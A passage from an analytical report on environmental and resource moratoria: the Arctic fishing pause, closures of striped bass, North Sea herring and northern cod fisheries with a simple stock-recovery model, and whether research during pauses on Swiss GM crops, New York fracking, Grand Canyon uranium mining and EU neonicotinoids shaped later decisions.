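The members have other means of pressure. Even with an American permit, The Metals Company needs ships, refineries and customers, and it may need firms from member countries for some of these. Governments could forbid their own companies to take part, as campaigners have urged. Singh and colleagues also describe a boycott by carmakers, banks and wholesalers. This would work much as the soy moratorium did, by withholding a market. It would be less effective if the American government or American manufacturers bought the metal, as they might, since one of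 the order's aims is to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers.

Michel, a former president of Seychelles who had called for a pause, wrote in *Kingston's Disappointment Should Not Extinguish Our Hope for the Deep Ocean* (2026) that the July session had disappointed him. A veteran delegate told the Earth Negotiations Bulletin that mining without agreed international rules would have been unthinkable some years earlier, but that nobody could now rule it out.

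### An Arctic fishery that never began

Ice covered the central Arctic Ocean as far back as records go, so nobody has ever fished there commercially. Part of its international waters is now free of ice for some of each year. In 2008 Congress passed a resolution calling for a fishing treaty, and President George W. Bush signed the resolution.

*This Arctic fishing treaty has kept Russia, China, and the US working* (Balton, 2026) describes the negotiations for the Central Arctic Ocean Fisheries Agreement, which its author, an American diplomat, chaired. The United States first reached an understanding with the other four countries on the central Arctic coast: Canada, Denmark, Norway and Russia. It then brought in Iceland, China, Japan, South Korea and the European Union, which between them had the main long-distance fishing fleets. The ten parties signed the agreement in October 2018, and it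 entered into force on June 25, 2021.

The parties to the Arctic fishing agreement committed not to fish commercially in the area for 16 years, until June 2037. After that, the pause extends for five years at a time unless a party objects. According to Balton, each party gained something. The United States limited foreign fishing near Alaska, while China, Japan and South Korea won recognition as countries with a say in the Arctic. None gave up the right to fish there eventually.

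The treaty also set up a joint research program to find out whether fishing could be sustainable. The Arctic Institute's *Charting New Waters* describes the scientific group that runs the program and is supposed to advise the parties on managing fish. The parties adopted a plan for carrying out the program in 2024 and approved the group's program of work in June 2025 (CAOFA Conference of the Parties, 2025). National projects have supplied some of the data, and *Japanese Arctic projects’ contributions to the Central Arctic Ocean Fisheries Agreement* (Nishino, 2026) summarizes Japan's work. The parties need these plans and baseline data to judge whether fishing would be safe. They have not yet made that judgment and still have more than ten years to do so.

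The parties have been slower to write rules for exploratory fishing, the small trial catches that would help scientists study the fish moving into the area. They missed the treaty's deadline of June 25, 2024, and gave themselves another year, according to WWF's *A milestone for the Central Arctic Ocean, a source of hope* (2026) and an earlier WWF account. As they prepared to meet in June 2026, they still had not agreed on who would approve fishing plans, how to enforce the rules on ships, or which ecosystems to protect. At a working group in Tokyo that February, the Inuit Circumpolar Council (2026) pressed them to keep Indigenous knowledge in the rules.

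No exploratory fishing can take place in the Arctic until the parties agree on the rules, so scientists go without the information that trial catches would provide. The Seabed Authority also missed a deadline for writing rules, but in its case the delay gave companies a legal argument for going ahead with mining.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 has disrupted the fishing agreement less than other Arctic diplomacy. The Arctic Council, the main forum for cooperation in the region, sharply reduced its work. But the fishing treaty's parties have met every year since 2022, and Balton says that Russian experts have taken part each time. Balton helped to write the treaty and is hardly neutral, but the official record shows that all ten parties sent delegates to the 2025 meeting in Tromsø. The countries at odds over Ukraine therefore still discuss a common set of fishing rules, though attendance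 alone does not prove that Russia shares data as freely as it would have in peacetime.

### Why outsiders matter more in one ocean

| | International seabed | Central Arctic Ocean |
|---|---|---|
| Capable actors | 21 contractors with the Authority, plus companies applying to the United States | The five coastal states and the main long-distance fleets |
| Important outsiders | The United States | None so far |
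| Sunk investment | Years of surveys and equipment | No commercial fishery |
| Visibility of a violation | High, since a mining ship works one site and needs a public permit | Fairly high, though a boat can switch off its tracking signal |

The number of actors explains only part of the difference. One willing government is enough to break a pause if companies can move to it, and The Metals Company already had subsidiaries in Nauru, Tonga and the United States. Fishing companies can move too, by registering their boats under another country's flag. The Arctic treaty binds only its ten parties, so a fishing company could avoid the pause this way if the fishing became profitable enough. Its boats would still be far from most markets, and the nearest ports belong to parties that want the pause to hold.

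Sunk investment probably matters more. Suppose a mining project costs 100 in total and will earn 90. No company would start it, because it would lose 10. But a company that has already spent 30 on surveys and equipment needs to spend only another 70 to earn the 90, so it gains 20 by going ahead. If a pause begins before anyone has spent the 30, nobody has to give up that 20. The Arctic pause began at that stage, while the campaign for a seabed pause gathered strength only after companies had explored for years.

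The visibility of deep-sea mining has made little difference so far. The Metals Company announced its plans to shareholders and the press, and the American government published notices of the applications. Satellites can help catch a participant that cheats in secret, but they cannot stop an outsider that acts openly and believes it has the right to.

The Arctic pause has also been easier to keep so far. Much of the area still freezes over, and nobody knows whether it will ever hold enough fish to support commercial fishing. Boats might have stayed away even without a treaty. The agreement will be harder to keep if scientists find a valuable stock, particularly as June 2037 approaches. By then some parties may have built ships that can work in the ice, which would give them a reason to object to an extension.

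## Fishing closures, where the pause itself repairs the damage

The Arctic agreement protects fish that nobody has started to catch. Most fishing closures begin much later, after a stock has collapsed. Unlike most other moratoria, a closure can work even if nobody does research or writes new rules while it lasts, because the stock can recover on its own as long as enough adult fish survive and find enough food. A pause on seabed mining, for example, achieves little unless somebody surveys the seabed or writes the rules.

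Managers may not need to know why the stock declined. Biologists who modeled the collapse of striped bass on the US Atlantic coast found that less fishing would immediately speed up the population's growth, whatever had caused the decline.

### How fast a stock grows back

A common starting point is the logistic growth equation:

next year's stock = B + rB(1 − B/K) − C

B is this year's stock and C is this year's catch. K is the carrying capacity, the largest stock the sea can support, and r is the growth rate when the stock is small and food is plentiful. Growth in tonnes is greatest when the stock is half of K.

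*Five centuries of cod catches in Eastern Canada* (Schijns, Froese and colleagues, 2021) estimates that northern cod, the stock off Newfoundland and Labrador, has a maximum growth rate (r) of 0.25 a year and a carrying capacity (K) of 6.0 million tonnes. If a stock with these values fell to 300,000 tonnes, or 5% of capacity, and fishing stopped, it would grow by about 71,000 tonnes in the first year, reach 845,000 tonnes after five years, and pass a quarter of capacity in the ninth.

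Very small stocks may grow more slowly than this, because more fish die of natural causes or each adult leaves fewer young. To allow for that, Schijns and colleagues multiply growth by 4B/K whenever the stock is below a quarter of capacity. At 300,000 tonnes, this cuts growth to a fifth of what it would otherwise be.

| Years to grow from 300,000 to 1.5 million tonnes | No catch | 10,000 tonnes a year | 50,000 tonnes a year |
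|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.25 | 9 | 9 | 14 |
| r = 0.10 | 20 | 24 | Never; the stock is gone in year 10 |
| r = 0.25, with weaker growth at low numbers | 20 | 30 | Never; the stock is gone in year 7 |

A catch of 10,000 tonnes a year makes almost no difference to a stock that grows normally, but it adds a decade to the recovery of one that grows poorly when its numbers are low. When a closure begins, managers usually can't tell which kind of stock they have.

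### Striped bass and the number that reopened the fishery

Many striped bass spawn in Chesapeake Bay and then migrate along the coast, so boats from one state can catch fish that another has protected. In 1981 the coastal states adopted a joint plan through the Atlantic States Marine Fisheries Commission (ASMFC), but no state had to follow it. In 1984 Congress passed a law that required states to carry out the commission's conservation measures and allowed the federal government to close the striped bass fishery in the waters of any state that refused (ASMFC 2023).

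In 1985 the commission tightened the plan to protect the fish born in 1982 until almost all the females could spawn at least once. Those fish were the first fairly large group in nearly a decade. Maryland went further and closed its fishery completely, and several other states also imposed moratoria.

The 1985 plan also specified when states could relax the rules. Maryland biologists regularly drag nets through the spawning areas and calculate the average number of fish less than a year old in each haul. According to ASMFC, the three-year average of this index had to exceed 8.0. The 1989 count raised it above that level, and Maryland reopened its fishery in 1990 under tight limits. ASMFC declared the stock recovered in 1995.

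Like an end date, this threshold was easy for anyone to check. The index also gave early notice, since striped bass take three or four years to reach a fishable size. But one good year could be enough to meet the threshold. Two years at 4 followed by one at 17 would average 8.3, even though two-thirds of the young fish would have been born in the third year.

The recovery didn't last. Chesapeake Bay Program's *Striped Bass* puts the total weight of adult females in 2017 at 151 million pounds. That was still above the level of the 1980s, but well below the 202 million pounds below which managers consider the stock overfished. Saving Seafood, a fishing industry site, reports seven straight years of below-average spawning in Maryland. It cites ASMFC's finding that the main causes of the decline were recreational overfishing, environmental conditions and disease.

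Large spawning striped bass have already rebounded under tighter rules, but young fish remain scarce, according to the Chesapeake Bay Foundation's *What's Next for Striped Bass in Maryland*. A closure can leave more adults in the water but cannot ensure that their young survive, so the second moratorium some people now want might achieve less than the first.

### North Sea herring, before and after anyone could close the fishery

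The North Sea held about 5 million tonnes of herring in the late 1940s. By the mid-1970s, fleets from at least 14 countries had reduced the spawning stock to less than 50,000 tonnes. Beyond 12 miles from shore, only an international commission could regulate the fleets, and it needed every member's agreement to impose a rule. *Comparison of two periods of North Sea herring stock management* (Simmonds, 2007) describes how members asked for more research and agreed to short seasonal closures while the stock shrank. When they finally set a catch limit, for 1975, it was 494,000 tonnes, too high to restrain their boats, which caught only 313,000.

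On January 1, 1977, the countries around the North Sea extended their fishing zones to 200 miles. Britain banned herring fishing in its zone from March 1. Dutch boats entered the zone in June, claiming traditional rights, and the Royal Navy arrested two of them. By the end of June, every country had stopped targeting North Sea herring. *Lessons learned from stock collapse and recovery of North Sea herring* (Dickey-Collas, Nash and colleagues, 2010) found that most fleets respected the ban, although local trawlers kept fishing in the Channel and boats could still land herring caught by accident. The catch fell from 175,000 tonnes in 1976 to 11,000 in 1978. Managers allowed a small southern fishery from 1981 and reopened the rest in June 1983.

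Measured as a whole, the herring stock recovered in five years, according to Stockholm University's *Drastic measures can lead to ecological and economic success*. But the herring that spawn in the southern North Sea and the Channel took about 25 years to rebuild.

The closure also did lasting damage to the industry. The Dutch fleet shrank from 50 herring trawlers to 12, and kippers lost popularity in Britain. When fishing resumed, so few buyers remained that processors turned some of the first catches into fishmeal. Some boats had switched to mackerel, while others had moved to nearby herring stocks.

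By 1995 the spawning stock had fallen again, to about 400,000 tonnes, the same as in 1970 and half the level scientists considered safe. This time managers cut the catch limit midway through the 1996 season, and the catch fell from 534,000 tonnes to 275,000. In 1997 the European Union and Norway agreed on a harvest control rule, which sets the fishing rate in advance based on the stock's size. By 2003 the stock had recovered without a closure.

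This is unusually good evidence that controlling the catch matters, because it compares the same stock at the same size under two systems. Simmonds found that the average number of young herring differed by only 1% between the periods leading up to the two low points. Acting early spared the industry a closure and let boats catch 1.4 million tonnes more in the eight years after 1995 than in the nine years from 1970.

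The rule has not prevented every decline. The stock fell below its safe threshold again in the mid-2000s, after several years in which few young herring survived. Fishing had also exceeded the planned rate, and Payne, Hatfield and colleagues thought that returning to that rate would probably solve the problem (*Recruitment in a changing environment*, 2009).

### Northern cod: two years that became thirty-two

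On July 2, 1992, Canada closed the northern cod fishery until the spring of 1994. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Crosbie Announces First steps in Northern Cod Recovery Plan* (1992) called this the only chance for the spawning stock to return quickly to its long-term average. Cod aged seven and older, the usual spawning age, were at about 10% of that average. The two-year term made some sense because many of the remaining fish were five or six years old and would soon be able to spawn. But according to the announcement, scientists had made no projections beyond 1992 because they could not tell whether cod would keep dying at such a high rate.

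Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) estimates that natural mortality among northern cod peaked at a rate of 2.5 around 1992–94. At that rate, only about 8% of the older fish would survive natural causes for a year, compared with at least two-thirds before the collapse. The spawning stock reached its lowest point in 1995, three years into the closure. The government had already extended the moratorium indefinitely in December 1993.

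Some fishing continued. The department's history, *A Recent Account of Canada’s Atlantic Cod Fishery*, describes small test fisheries, a limited commercial reopening in 1999, and another closure in 2003. The government later allowed a small inshore "stewardship" fishery. Schijns and colleagues put annual catches after 1992 at 400 to 13,000 tonnes and argue that this was enough to hold back the recovery.

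Government scientists attribute the cod's slow recovery more to a shortage of capelin, the small fish that cod eat, than to fishing. Capelin collapsed in 1991 and has not fully recovered. The scientists' estimates support this explanation for recent decades, with fishing mortality below 0.05 since 2004 and natural mortality averaging 0.47 since 1995. Fishing was probably the smaller cause, though the growth table shows that even a small catch could have delayed recovery by years if the stock grew poorly at low numbers.

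Nearly 30,000 people in Newfoundland and Labrador lost their jobs, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Cod Moratorium of 1992*. Emergency aid started at C$225 a week for ten weeks. Between 1992 and 2001, the federal government spent C$3.9 billion on income support and other help for the whole Atlantic fishing industry. The Government of Newfoundland and Labrador reported that one five-year, C$1.9 billion program was on course to run out of money a year early, partly because officials had underestimated how many people it would cover.

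### The disputed reopening

Canada reopened the commercial northern cod fishery in June 2024 after scientists changed the measure of recovery. Fisheries and Oceans Canada sets a limit for each stock, below which it considers the stock to be in a "critical zone". In 2023 scientists extended their model of northern cod back from 1983 to 1954 and recalculated the limit. The old limit was roughly 40% higher than the new one, according to the department's *Stock Assessment to 2024* (2024), while estimates of the stock since 1983 were largely unchanged. In 2024 the spawning stock was 1.2 times the new limit, but it would have been about 14% below the old one.

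In The Independent's *DFO ‘rolling the dice’ with cod fishery announcement, says scientist*, the fisheries scientist George Rose called the revised limit "just a change in the goalposts". But thirty more years of data were a good reason to revise it, and the fisheries department said it allowed commercial fishing on other stocks in the same condition.

The new limit still didn't require a larger catch. Officials had recommended keeping the stewardship fishery at 13,000 tonnes, according to *Federal Fisheries Minister Chose to Re-Open Northern Cod Commercial Fishery* (2024), by the fishers' union FFAW-Unifor. The union was suing to stop the reopening, but it was citing documents the government had given the court. The minister chose 18,000 tonnes and let offshore boats back in. Political advisers thought reopening would be "politically a victory", according to a briefing note reported in National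 Fisherman's *Minister ignored DFO advice by opening cod fishery*. A federal judge declined to halt the reopening.

In 2025 the Canadian government raised the northern cod catch limit to 38,000 tonnes. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern cod commercial fishery* (2025) gave a 73% probability that the stock would stay out of the critical zone. But the department's *Stock Assessment to 2025* (2025) estimated a 71% chance that the stock would shrink by 2028 with catches near that level, and a 59% chance with no fishing.

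Instead, the stock grew as capelin became more plentiful. The 2026 assessment estimates 542,000 tonnes of spawning cod, up from 449,000 a year earlier. On June 12, 2026, the government raised the limit to 59,000 tonnes, and Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026) said the stock was in the "healthy zone" for the first time since 1992. The department defined the threshold for that zone only after its 2025 assessment. Its scientists also left out tagging data from 2020 onward, which conflicted with their surveys and catch records. They warned that the stock's official status has tended to improve more than the stock itself.

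Oceans North (2026), a conservation group, wanted total catches held at 42,867 tonnes, partly because nobody fully monitors recreational fishing. The assessment puts the chance that the stock would shrink by 2029 at 36% with that catch and 44% with a catch of 64,301 tonnes, which is close to the total that Oceans North expects under the new limit. At the higher catch, there is also a 5% chance that the stock would return to the critical zone. If the new estimates are right, the 2026 increase is therefore easier to defend than the 2025 increase.

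### Why the cod took longest

Control of the catch best explains the difference between the two herring declines, and the 1984 law made the striped bass plan similarly enforceable. Catch control explains less about cod. Canada kept the catch low after 1992, but the stock stayed small for decades because so many fish died of other causes. Even when the catch is fully controlled, a stock can grow only as fast as its food supply and survival allow, which is also why some whale populations have needed decades to rebuild.

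A measurable reopening condition can make a reopening easier to trust, though it doesn't make the fish stock grow. The striped bass states agreed on their threshold in 1985, before anyone knew when the index would reach it. Canada set a reopening date first, and scientists later revised the limit while the fishing industry was waiting for a decision. Even a sound revision will look suspicious in those circumstances. The government could have reduced suspicion by publishing the stock's status under both limits for a few years, or by agreeing beforehand on how large a catch each stock level would allow.

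The two-year term also led the government to plan for too short a closure. It first offered aid to people who expected to return to fishing in 1994. If ministers had asked how long recovery would take with poor growth and a small continuing catch, they might have planned for 20 or 30 years and spent more of the early money helping people find other work.

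## Whether research done during a pause decided anything

Unlike a fishing closure, a pause meant to find out whether an activity is safe depends on research. That research may never be funded, may finish after the decision it was supposed to inform, or may finish in time but not change the decision.

Governments commissioned research during pauses on genetically modified crops in Switzerland, shale gas in New York, uranium mining near the Grand Canyon and insecticides in the European Union. The Swiss research produced the most reassuring results of the four, but the Swiss pause is due to last until 2030.

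### A Swiss research plan longer than the moratorium

On November 27, 2005, Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on the commercial growing of genetically modified (GM) crops. It exempted research, including outdoor trials. Five days later the government commissioned National Research Programme 59 to study the benefits and risks of GM plants, with a budget of 12 million Swiss francs.

The programme could not have finished before the moratorium ended, even if everything had gone well. The Swiss National Science Foundation's plan, *Benefits and Risks of the Deliberate Release of Genetically Modified Plants*, allowed until April 2007 to choose the projects and another four years to carry them out, so the research would end in spring 2011, several months after the moratorium. The foundation promised an interim report in autumn 2009, which could draw on at most two seasons of field experiments.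 It also warned that with so little time and money, the programme could not give definitive answers about particular plants.

The projects started a few months late, in the second half of 2007. In June 2008 vandals damaged a test field in Zurich, and the programme received another 3 million francs to protect its outdoor trials. The interim report reached the government in November 2009. According to the Swiss National Science Foundation, the researchers had so far found no new environmental risks, and none specific to Switzerland.

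In March 2010 parliament extended the moratorium by three years, partly to wait for the final results, so the first effect of the research was to lengthen the pause. The Swiss National Science Foundation's final report, *Nutzen und Risiken der Freisetzung gentechnisch veränderter Pflanzen*, came out on August 28, 2012, 21 months after the original end date and 15 months before the new one.

The programme paid for 30 projects. Eleven of them, costing 3.2 million francs, looked for environmental harm. In nine of these, research groups jointly studied how GM wheat at two sites affected insects, wild grasses, root fungi, soil microbes and neighboring plants. None of the eleven found a risk from genetic engineering itself, consistent with more than 1,000 studies worldwide that the programme reviewed. Field trials abroad had found some harm, such as resistant pests and damage to other species,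 but conventional crops and bad farming can cause the same problems.

The researchers did no health experiments of their own, because long-term studies would not have fitted into the programme. They relied on a review of foreign studies, which had found no harm to people or animals from GM crops on the market.

The programme also found that GM crops could lower a Swiss farmer's production costs, but the gain was small compared with the farm's total income and never larger than the government's direct payments to farmers.

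### Why the findings did not end the Swiss pause

In February 2012, six months before the final report, the farmer and legislator Markus Ritter proposed keeping the moratorium until 2017. According to TagesWoche's *Scientists' findings don't satisfy politicians*, 121 of his colleagues in the 200-seat lower house backed him. Parliament had extended the moratorium so that it could see the report, but a majority of the house took a position before it came out. In 2013, parliament approved the extension to 2017.

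For many supporters, safety was never the main issue. The Swiss Federal Council's *Botschaft zur Änderung des Gentechnikgesetzes* (2021) explains that the sponsors of the 2005 vote mainly wanted to let Swiss farmers present their products as GM-free and to respect the wishes of a public that mostly disliked GM food. Field trials can't show that these aims are mistaken, because a farmer could accept all the safety findings and still prefer the marketing advantage. An official of the farmers' union told TagesWoche that GM crops would have to make ecological, agricultural and economic sense, and that they did not yet do any of these. The programme's ecological findings contradicted him, but its economic findings gave farmers little reason to want the crops.

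Other supporters disputed the findings. Greenpeace objected that the health studies in the review were too short, that industry had often paid for them, and that small test plots could not show the effects of growing GM crops on an industrial scale. The Swiss Working Group on Genetic Engineering called the report biased, according to Informationsdienst Gentechnik's *Swiss GMO study based on industry data* (2012). The objection to industry funding is stronger against the literature review than against the Swiss field trials, which used plants from public and university laboratories. The objection that the studies were too short is harder to answer, because the programme had ruled out long-term health studies.

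The government's ethics committee on biotechnology (ECNH) argued more generally in *Release of genetically modified plants* that laboratory tests cannot establish that a GM plant is completely safe, because it can have rare or delayed effects that nobody expects. A small minority of the committee therefore opposed any release for the foreseeable future. A large majority would allow a release once people knew enough to assess the risks and could judge them acceptable for anyone exposed. Research could meet the majority's condition, but almost no result would resolve the minority's objection.

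Business groups, the federal biosafety committee and the government's agricultural research institute all opposed another extension of the moratorium in 2021. The programme's steering committee had argued that regulators should judge a new plant by its properties and not by how breeders made it. The United States and Canada complained that the Swiss policy was protectionist.

Of the 116 organizations and governments that gave a view in the 2021 consultation, 80% supported extending the moratorium, including all 25 cantons that replied. Switzerland's scientific academies, its universities and the science foundation that had run the programme declined to take a side, saying that the decision did not rest on scientific criteria.

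The research had some influence on the government, if not on parliament. The programme had suggested that special zones for GM crops would reduce the cost of keeping them apart from other crops, and in 2016 the government proposed a law to allow them. Parliament rejected the proposal and extended the moratorium to the end of 2021. It also deleted an instruction to the government to write rules under which GM and non-GM farming could coexist, so the moratorium no longer came with any duty to prepare for its end.

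If a pause lasts long enough, new technology can make its original research questions out of date. In 2012, the same year as the final report, scientists showed that they could reprogram a bacterial system called CRISPR to cut DNA at a chosen point. This let breeders edit a plant's genes without adding any from another species. When the government asked for the 2021 extension, it argued that too little was known about these gene-edited plants, which the Swiss wheat trials had not covered.

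Parliament extended the moratorium to the end of 2025 and told the government to draft a law on some of the new plants by mid-2024. The government missed that deadline twice, partly because it wanted to see what the European Union would do, as the Swiss National Council's Committee for Science, Education and Culture reported in *Verlängerung des bestehenden Gentechnik-Moratoriums* (2024). The committee proposed two more years, and the government asked for five. The lower house approved five by 153 votes to 42, according to Bluewin's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years*. In June 2025 parliament completed the fifth extension, which runs to the end of 2030 and will bring the total length of the moratorium, originally set for five years, to 25.

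### New York and the meaning of uncertainty

In 2008 New York began an environmental review of high-volume hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, in which drillers force large amounts of water and chemicals underground to release gas from shale. The state did not let companies use the method during the review, which created a de facto pause with no legislative vote and no end date. The state's health department later did a separate review of the risks to people.

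On December 17, 2014, six weeks after Governor Andrew Cuomo won re-election, the acting health commissioner, Howard Zucker, recommended that New York not allow fracking. The state formally banned it on June 29, 2015. *New York State Moves to Ban Fracking, Citing Health Concerns* (Starbuck, 2014) reports in a later update that New York was the first state with significant shale gas to do so. The pause lasted until the research was finished, so the research could not arrive too late for the decision.

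Whether the evidence supported a fracking ban depends on what one thinks uncertainty justifies. The environmental law group Earthjustice, in *After Almost Seven Years, New York State Completes Environmental Review of Fracking*, described the final review as the basis for concluding that fracking was too dangerous. The health department was more guarded. In its concluding paragraph, quoted in *Fracking NY State Report Reveals* (2014), it reported "significant uncertainties" about what harm fracking might do to people's health, how likely the harm was and how well some safeguards would work. It recommended that fracking not go ahead "until the science provides sufficient information" about the risk and whether the state could manage it.

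A supporter of drilling could fairly reply that this was an argument for more research, and that a few closely monitored wells would have produced some. Companies were already fracking in other states, so New York could also have studied the people who lived near those wells. Fazio and Strell (2015) summed up the report in much the same way in their title, *Fracking Report Concludes More Health Studies Are Needed*. Zucker gave his opponents another argument when he said he had asked himself whether he would live in a community that allowed fracking and had answered no. That was a personal judgment about acceptable risk, which the studies could inform but not determine.

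Supporters of the ban could answer that the state did not have to prove harm before refusing to take a risk. Some illnesses take years to appear, and polluted groundwater can be very hard to clean. *New York Will Prohibit Hydraulic Fracturing for Shale Gas Development*, by the law firm Babst Calland, reports that Zucker said it would be "reckless" to proceed before there was "more authoritative research".

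That is a good argument for continuing a pause but a weaker one for a ban, because the health department had recommended waiting for knowledge that might still arrive. The recommendation was in effect a conditional moratorium, but it did not name a study or a level of risk that would satisfy the condition. The environmental department then prohibited fracking outright. Nobody can know whether Cuomo would have allowed drilling if the health department had been more reassuring, but a report that found mostly uncertainty was enough for the state to keep blocking it.

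### Uranium research that needed working mines

The Colorado Plateau around the Grand Canyon has rich uranium deposits. In July 2009 the US interior secretary closed about a million acres of federal land there to new mining claims for two years. The US Geological Survey's *Breccia-pipe uranium mining in northern Arizona* (2011) describes the short studies the agency carried out during this pause to estimate how much uranium the closure would affect and to examine the damage from earlier mines.

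Officials had these studies in time and used them in deciding on a second pause, but the studies also showed how much remained unknown. On January 9, 2012, the Interior Department withdrew 1,006,545 acres from new claims for 20 years, ten times as long as the first pause and the longest term that federal law allows for an area of that size. A later director of the USGS said that the limited amount of scientific data was a key factor in the decision.

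The USGS then wrote a 15-year science plan, which was scheduled to end years before the withdrawal did. Its scientists would sample soil, dust, plants and animals at mine sites before, during and after mining to tell which contamination the mines had caused. This required mines to open and close during the study.

The withdrawal exempted valid existing rights, so mines could still open under older claims. Federal agencies expected about a dozen to do so, and the science plan assumed that two would open and close before the withdrawal ended. But in 2018 the Arizona Daily Star reported that one of the two was still going through permitting. The other, the Canyon Mine, about six miles from the park's South Rim entrance, was on hold until uranium prices rose. The research was also receiving only about half the annual funding the USGS said it needed, and President Trump's budget proposal for 2019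 would have eliminated it.

The Canyon Mine, since renamed Pinyon Plain, finally began producing ore around the end of 2023. The USGS had sampled the area before then, so its scientists could compare conditions before and after. The exemption for existing rights, which badly weakened Indonesia's forest freeze, gave researchers in Arizona the working mine their plan required, but it also left them dependent on the uranium price.

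The USGS has sampled groundwater across the region since 2014, and its findings so far are useful but incomplete. It found generally low concentrations of uranium, with hot spots near active and abandoned mines, according to House Natural Resources Committee Democrats' *Grijalva Touts USGS Findings, Demonstration that Grand Canyon Withdrawal is Working*. Some samples from downstream of the abandoned Orphan Lode Mine contained nearly ten times the federal limit for uranium in drinking water.

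The Democrats who publicized these results considered them a reason to close the land permanently. They could be right, but the results also suggest that the contamination is local. Companies dig where the rock already contains uranium, so a hot spot near a mine does not prove that the mine caused it. Baseline samples are the best way to tell whether it did, and the scientists are still collecting them. Mann, Duniway and Hinck (2026), in *Vegetation cover and composition in environments surrounding uranium mines*, found that the plants around the mines differed from those in a reference area, but that both were normal for the region. Fourteen years into a 20-year withdrawal, they offered their data as a possible baseline for future work.

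The main political decision came before the USGS findings were complete. In August 2023 President Biden proclaimed a national monument over most of the withdrawn land, which barred new claims there with no end date. If a later president abolished the monument, the 2012 withdrawal would still cover the land until January 2032 unless the government ended that too. Officials could then use the USGS findings to decide whether to keep the land closed, if the findings are complete by then.

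### Neonicotinoids in the European Union

Neonicotinoids are insecticides that farmers often apply as a seed coating. In 2013, after its food safety agency, EFSA, reported a risk to bees, the European Union restricted three of them: clothianidin, imidacloprid and thiamethoxam. Farmers could no longer use them on crops that attract bees, such as sunflowers, oilseed rape and maize. The restrictions had no end date, but the European Commission promised to begin a review of new evidence within two years.

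EFSA did ask for data two years later, in 2015. It finished its review on February 28, 2018, almost five years after the restrictions became law. This time the agency considered wild bees as well as honeybees, and it surveyed more than 1,500 studies, according to Scientific American's *E.U. Expected to Vote on Pesticide Ban after Major Scientific Review*. EFSA's *Neonicotinoids* concluded that most uses of the three insecticides posed a risk to bees.

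This time the decision came only two months after the review. On April 27, 2018, EU governments backed a ban on all outdoor use of the three insecticides, according to Country Guide's *EU nations back ban on all outdoor neonic use* (2018). From December 19, when the ban took effect, farmers could use them only in permanent greenhouses.

The Commission had already proposed the outdoor ban, so the review was not the only cause. A spokeswoman told Insurance Journal (2018) that EFSA's findings strengthened the scientific basis for the ban. The proposal itself rested on earlier research. After 2013, the manufacturers Syngenta and Bayer had to supply data to confirm that the remaining uses were safe, and EFSA had concluded from the data that the outdoor uses could not be considered safe. Because the companies had to show their products were safe, gaps in the evidence counted against them.

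The industry accepted that neonicotinoids might pose some risk to bees but said EFSA had exaggerated it. It argued that field evidence did not show that neonicotinoids alone were responsible for the decline of bees, and that without the insecticides farmers would need more land to grow the same amount of food. AgriBusiness Global's *EU Neonicotinoid Ban Removes Vital Tools in Global Fight Against Pests* also objected to EFSA's method, which used a 2013 guidance document on bees that EU governments had never approved.

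The objection to the guidance is serious, because a regulator should ideally settle how it will measure harm before it looks at the results. But the governments that had not agreed on the method then voted for the ban. Bayer and Syngenta had also challenged the 2013 restrictions in court, and they lost in 2018. In *Court Upholds Restrictions on Neonicotinoids*, Bozzini and Stokes (2018) call the ruling a precautionary approach to evidence.

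The ban did not end neonicotinoid use everywhere, because EU law lets governments temporarily permit a banned pesticide in an emergency. Governments have used this exemption for neonicotinoids so often that it starts to look like an ordinary permit. They granted 236 emergency exemptions for banned pesticides between 2019 and 2022, and nearly half were for neonicotinoids, according to Radio Free's *Good News for Bees as Top EU Court Closes Pesticide Loophole* (2023).

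On January 19, 2023, in a case about six Belgian permits for sugar beet and other crops, the EU's top court ruled that governments could not use the emergency clause to allow seeds treated with neonicotinoids that the EU had expressly banned. Officials from 24 member states met the Commission the next month to discuss the ruling, but PAN Europe, one of the groups that had brought the case, complained in *EU Court of Justice ruling C-162/21 on emergency authorisations not implemented* that it was not being carried out. The research had settled what the rule should be by 2018, but it took a lawsuit and almost five more years to limit the exceptions.

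### Planned and actual durations

| Case | Original pause | Research as planned | Research as carried out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss GM crops | Five years, to November 2010 | April 2007 to spring 2011 | Late 2007 to the end of 2011, with a final report in August 2012 | Pause extended five times, to the end of 2030 |
| New York shale gas | No end date | No set end date | 2008 to 2015 | Ban in June 2015 |
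| Grand Canyon uranium | Two years from July 2009, then 20 years to January 2032 | Short studies within two years, then a 15-year plan | Short studies finished in time; baseline reports still appearing in 2026 | Land closed to new claims, then mostly included in a national monument |
| EU neonicotinoids | No end date | Review to begin within two years | Call for data in 2015, review finished in February 2018 | Outdoor ban in December 2018 |

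Late research disrupted the original plan most in Switzerland, because the Swiss moratorium would have lapsed on a fixed day. Parliament had to vote in March 2010, just over four years after the moratorium began, when most of the research projects were still running. The EU's restrictions continued by default, so its review could take years longer than bee-keepers or manufacturers might have expected without forcing a vote before it was finished. The delay hurt the manufacturers, who could not sell the products for the restricted uses in the meantime.

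A sponsor who wants a pause to lapse by default should therefore plan the research by counting back from the vote, not from the last day of the pause. The Swiss programme needed 16 months to choose the projects, at least three growing seasons, and then time for the scientists to write their report and for parliament to act. Seven years would have been more realistic than five, although the extra time would not have made the farmers' union want GM crops.

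### What made research count

Funding and punctuality only partly explain whether the research decided anything. The Swiss programme had a clear budget, which grew when the programme ran into trouble, and it reported more than a year before the extended moratorium ended. The EU's review was supposed to begin within two years and took far longer, but it directly informed a vote.

The EU had an advantage over Switzerland because its officials already knew which question the research had to answer. To keep an insecticide on the market, its makers had to satisfy regulators that it was safe for bees. EFSA reported on that question, the Commission had to propose a response, and governments then voted on it. Swiss voters and legislators never said which finding would lead them to lift the moratorium. Many of them cared about GM-free marketing or consumer choice, which the safety research did not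 address. In whaling, similarly, scientists produced a formula for setting safe catches, but governments did not use it to end the pause.

Whether the findings favor restriction or reassurance may matter just as much. Swiss researchers found little risk, New York's health department found mostly uncertainty and EFSA found harm, yet all three governments kept or tightened their restrictions. EFSA's review also supported what the Commission had already proposed, so it didn't test the harder case, in which research has to persuade officials to change course. Four cases are too few to show that reassuring research never ends a pause. The 1970s pause on recombinant DNA research ended once scientists had agreed on safety rules, but the people who made that decision were also the ones who wanted to resume.

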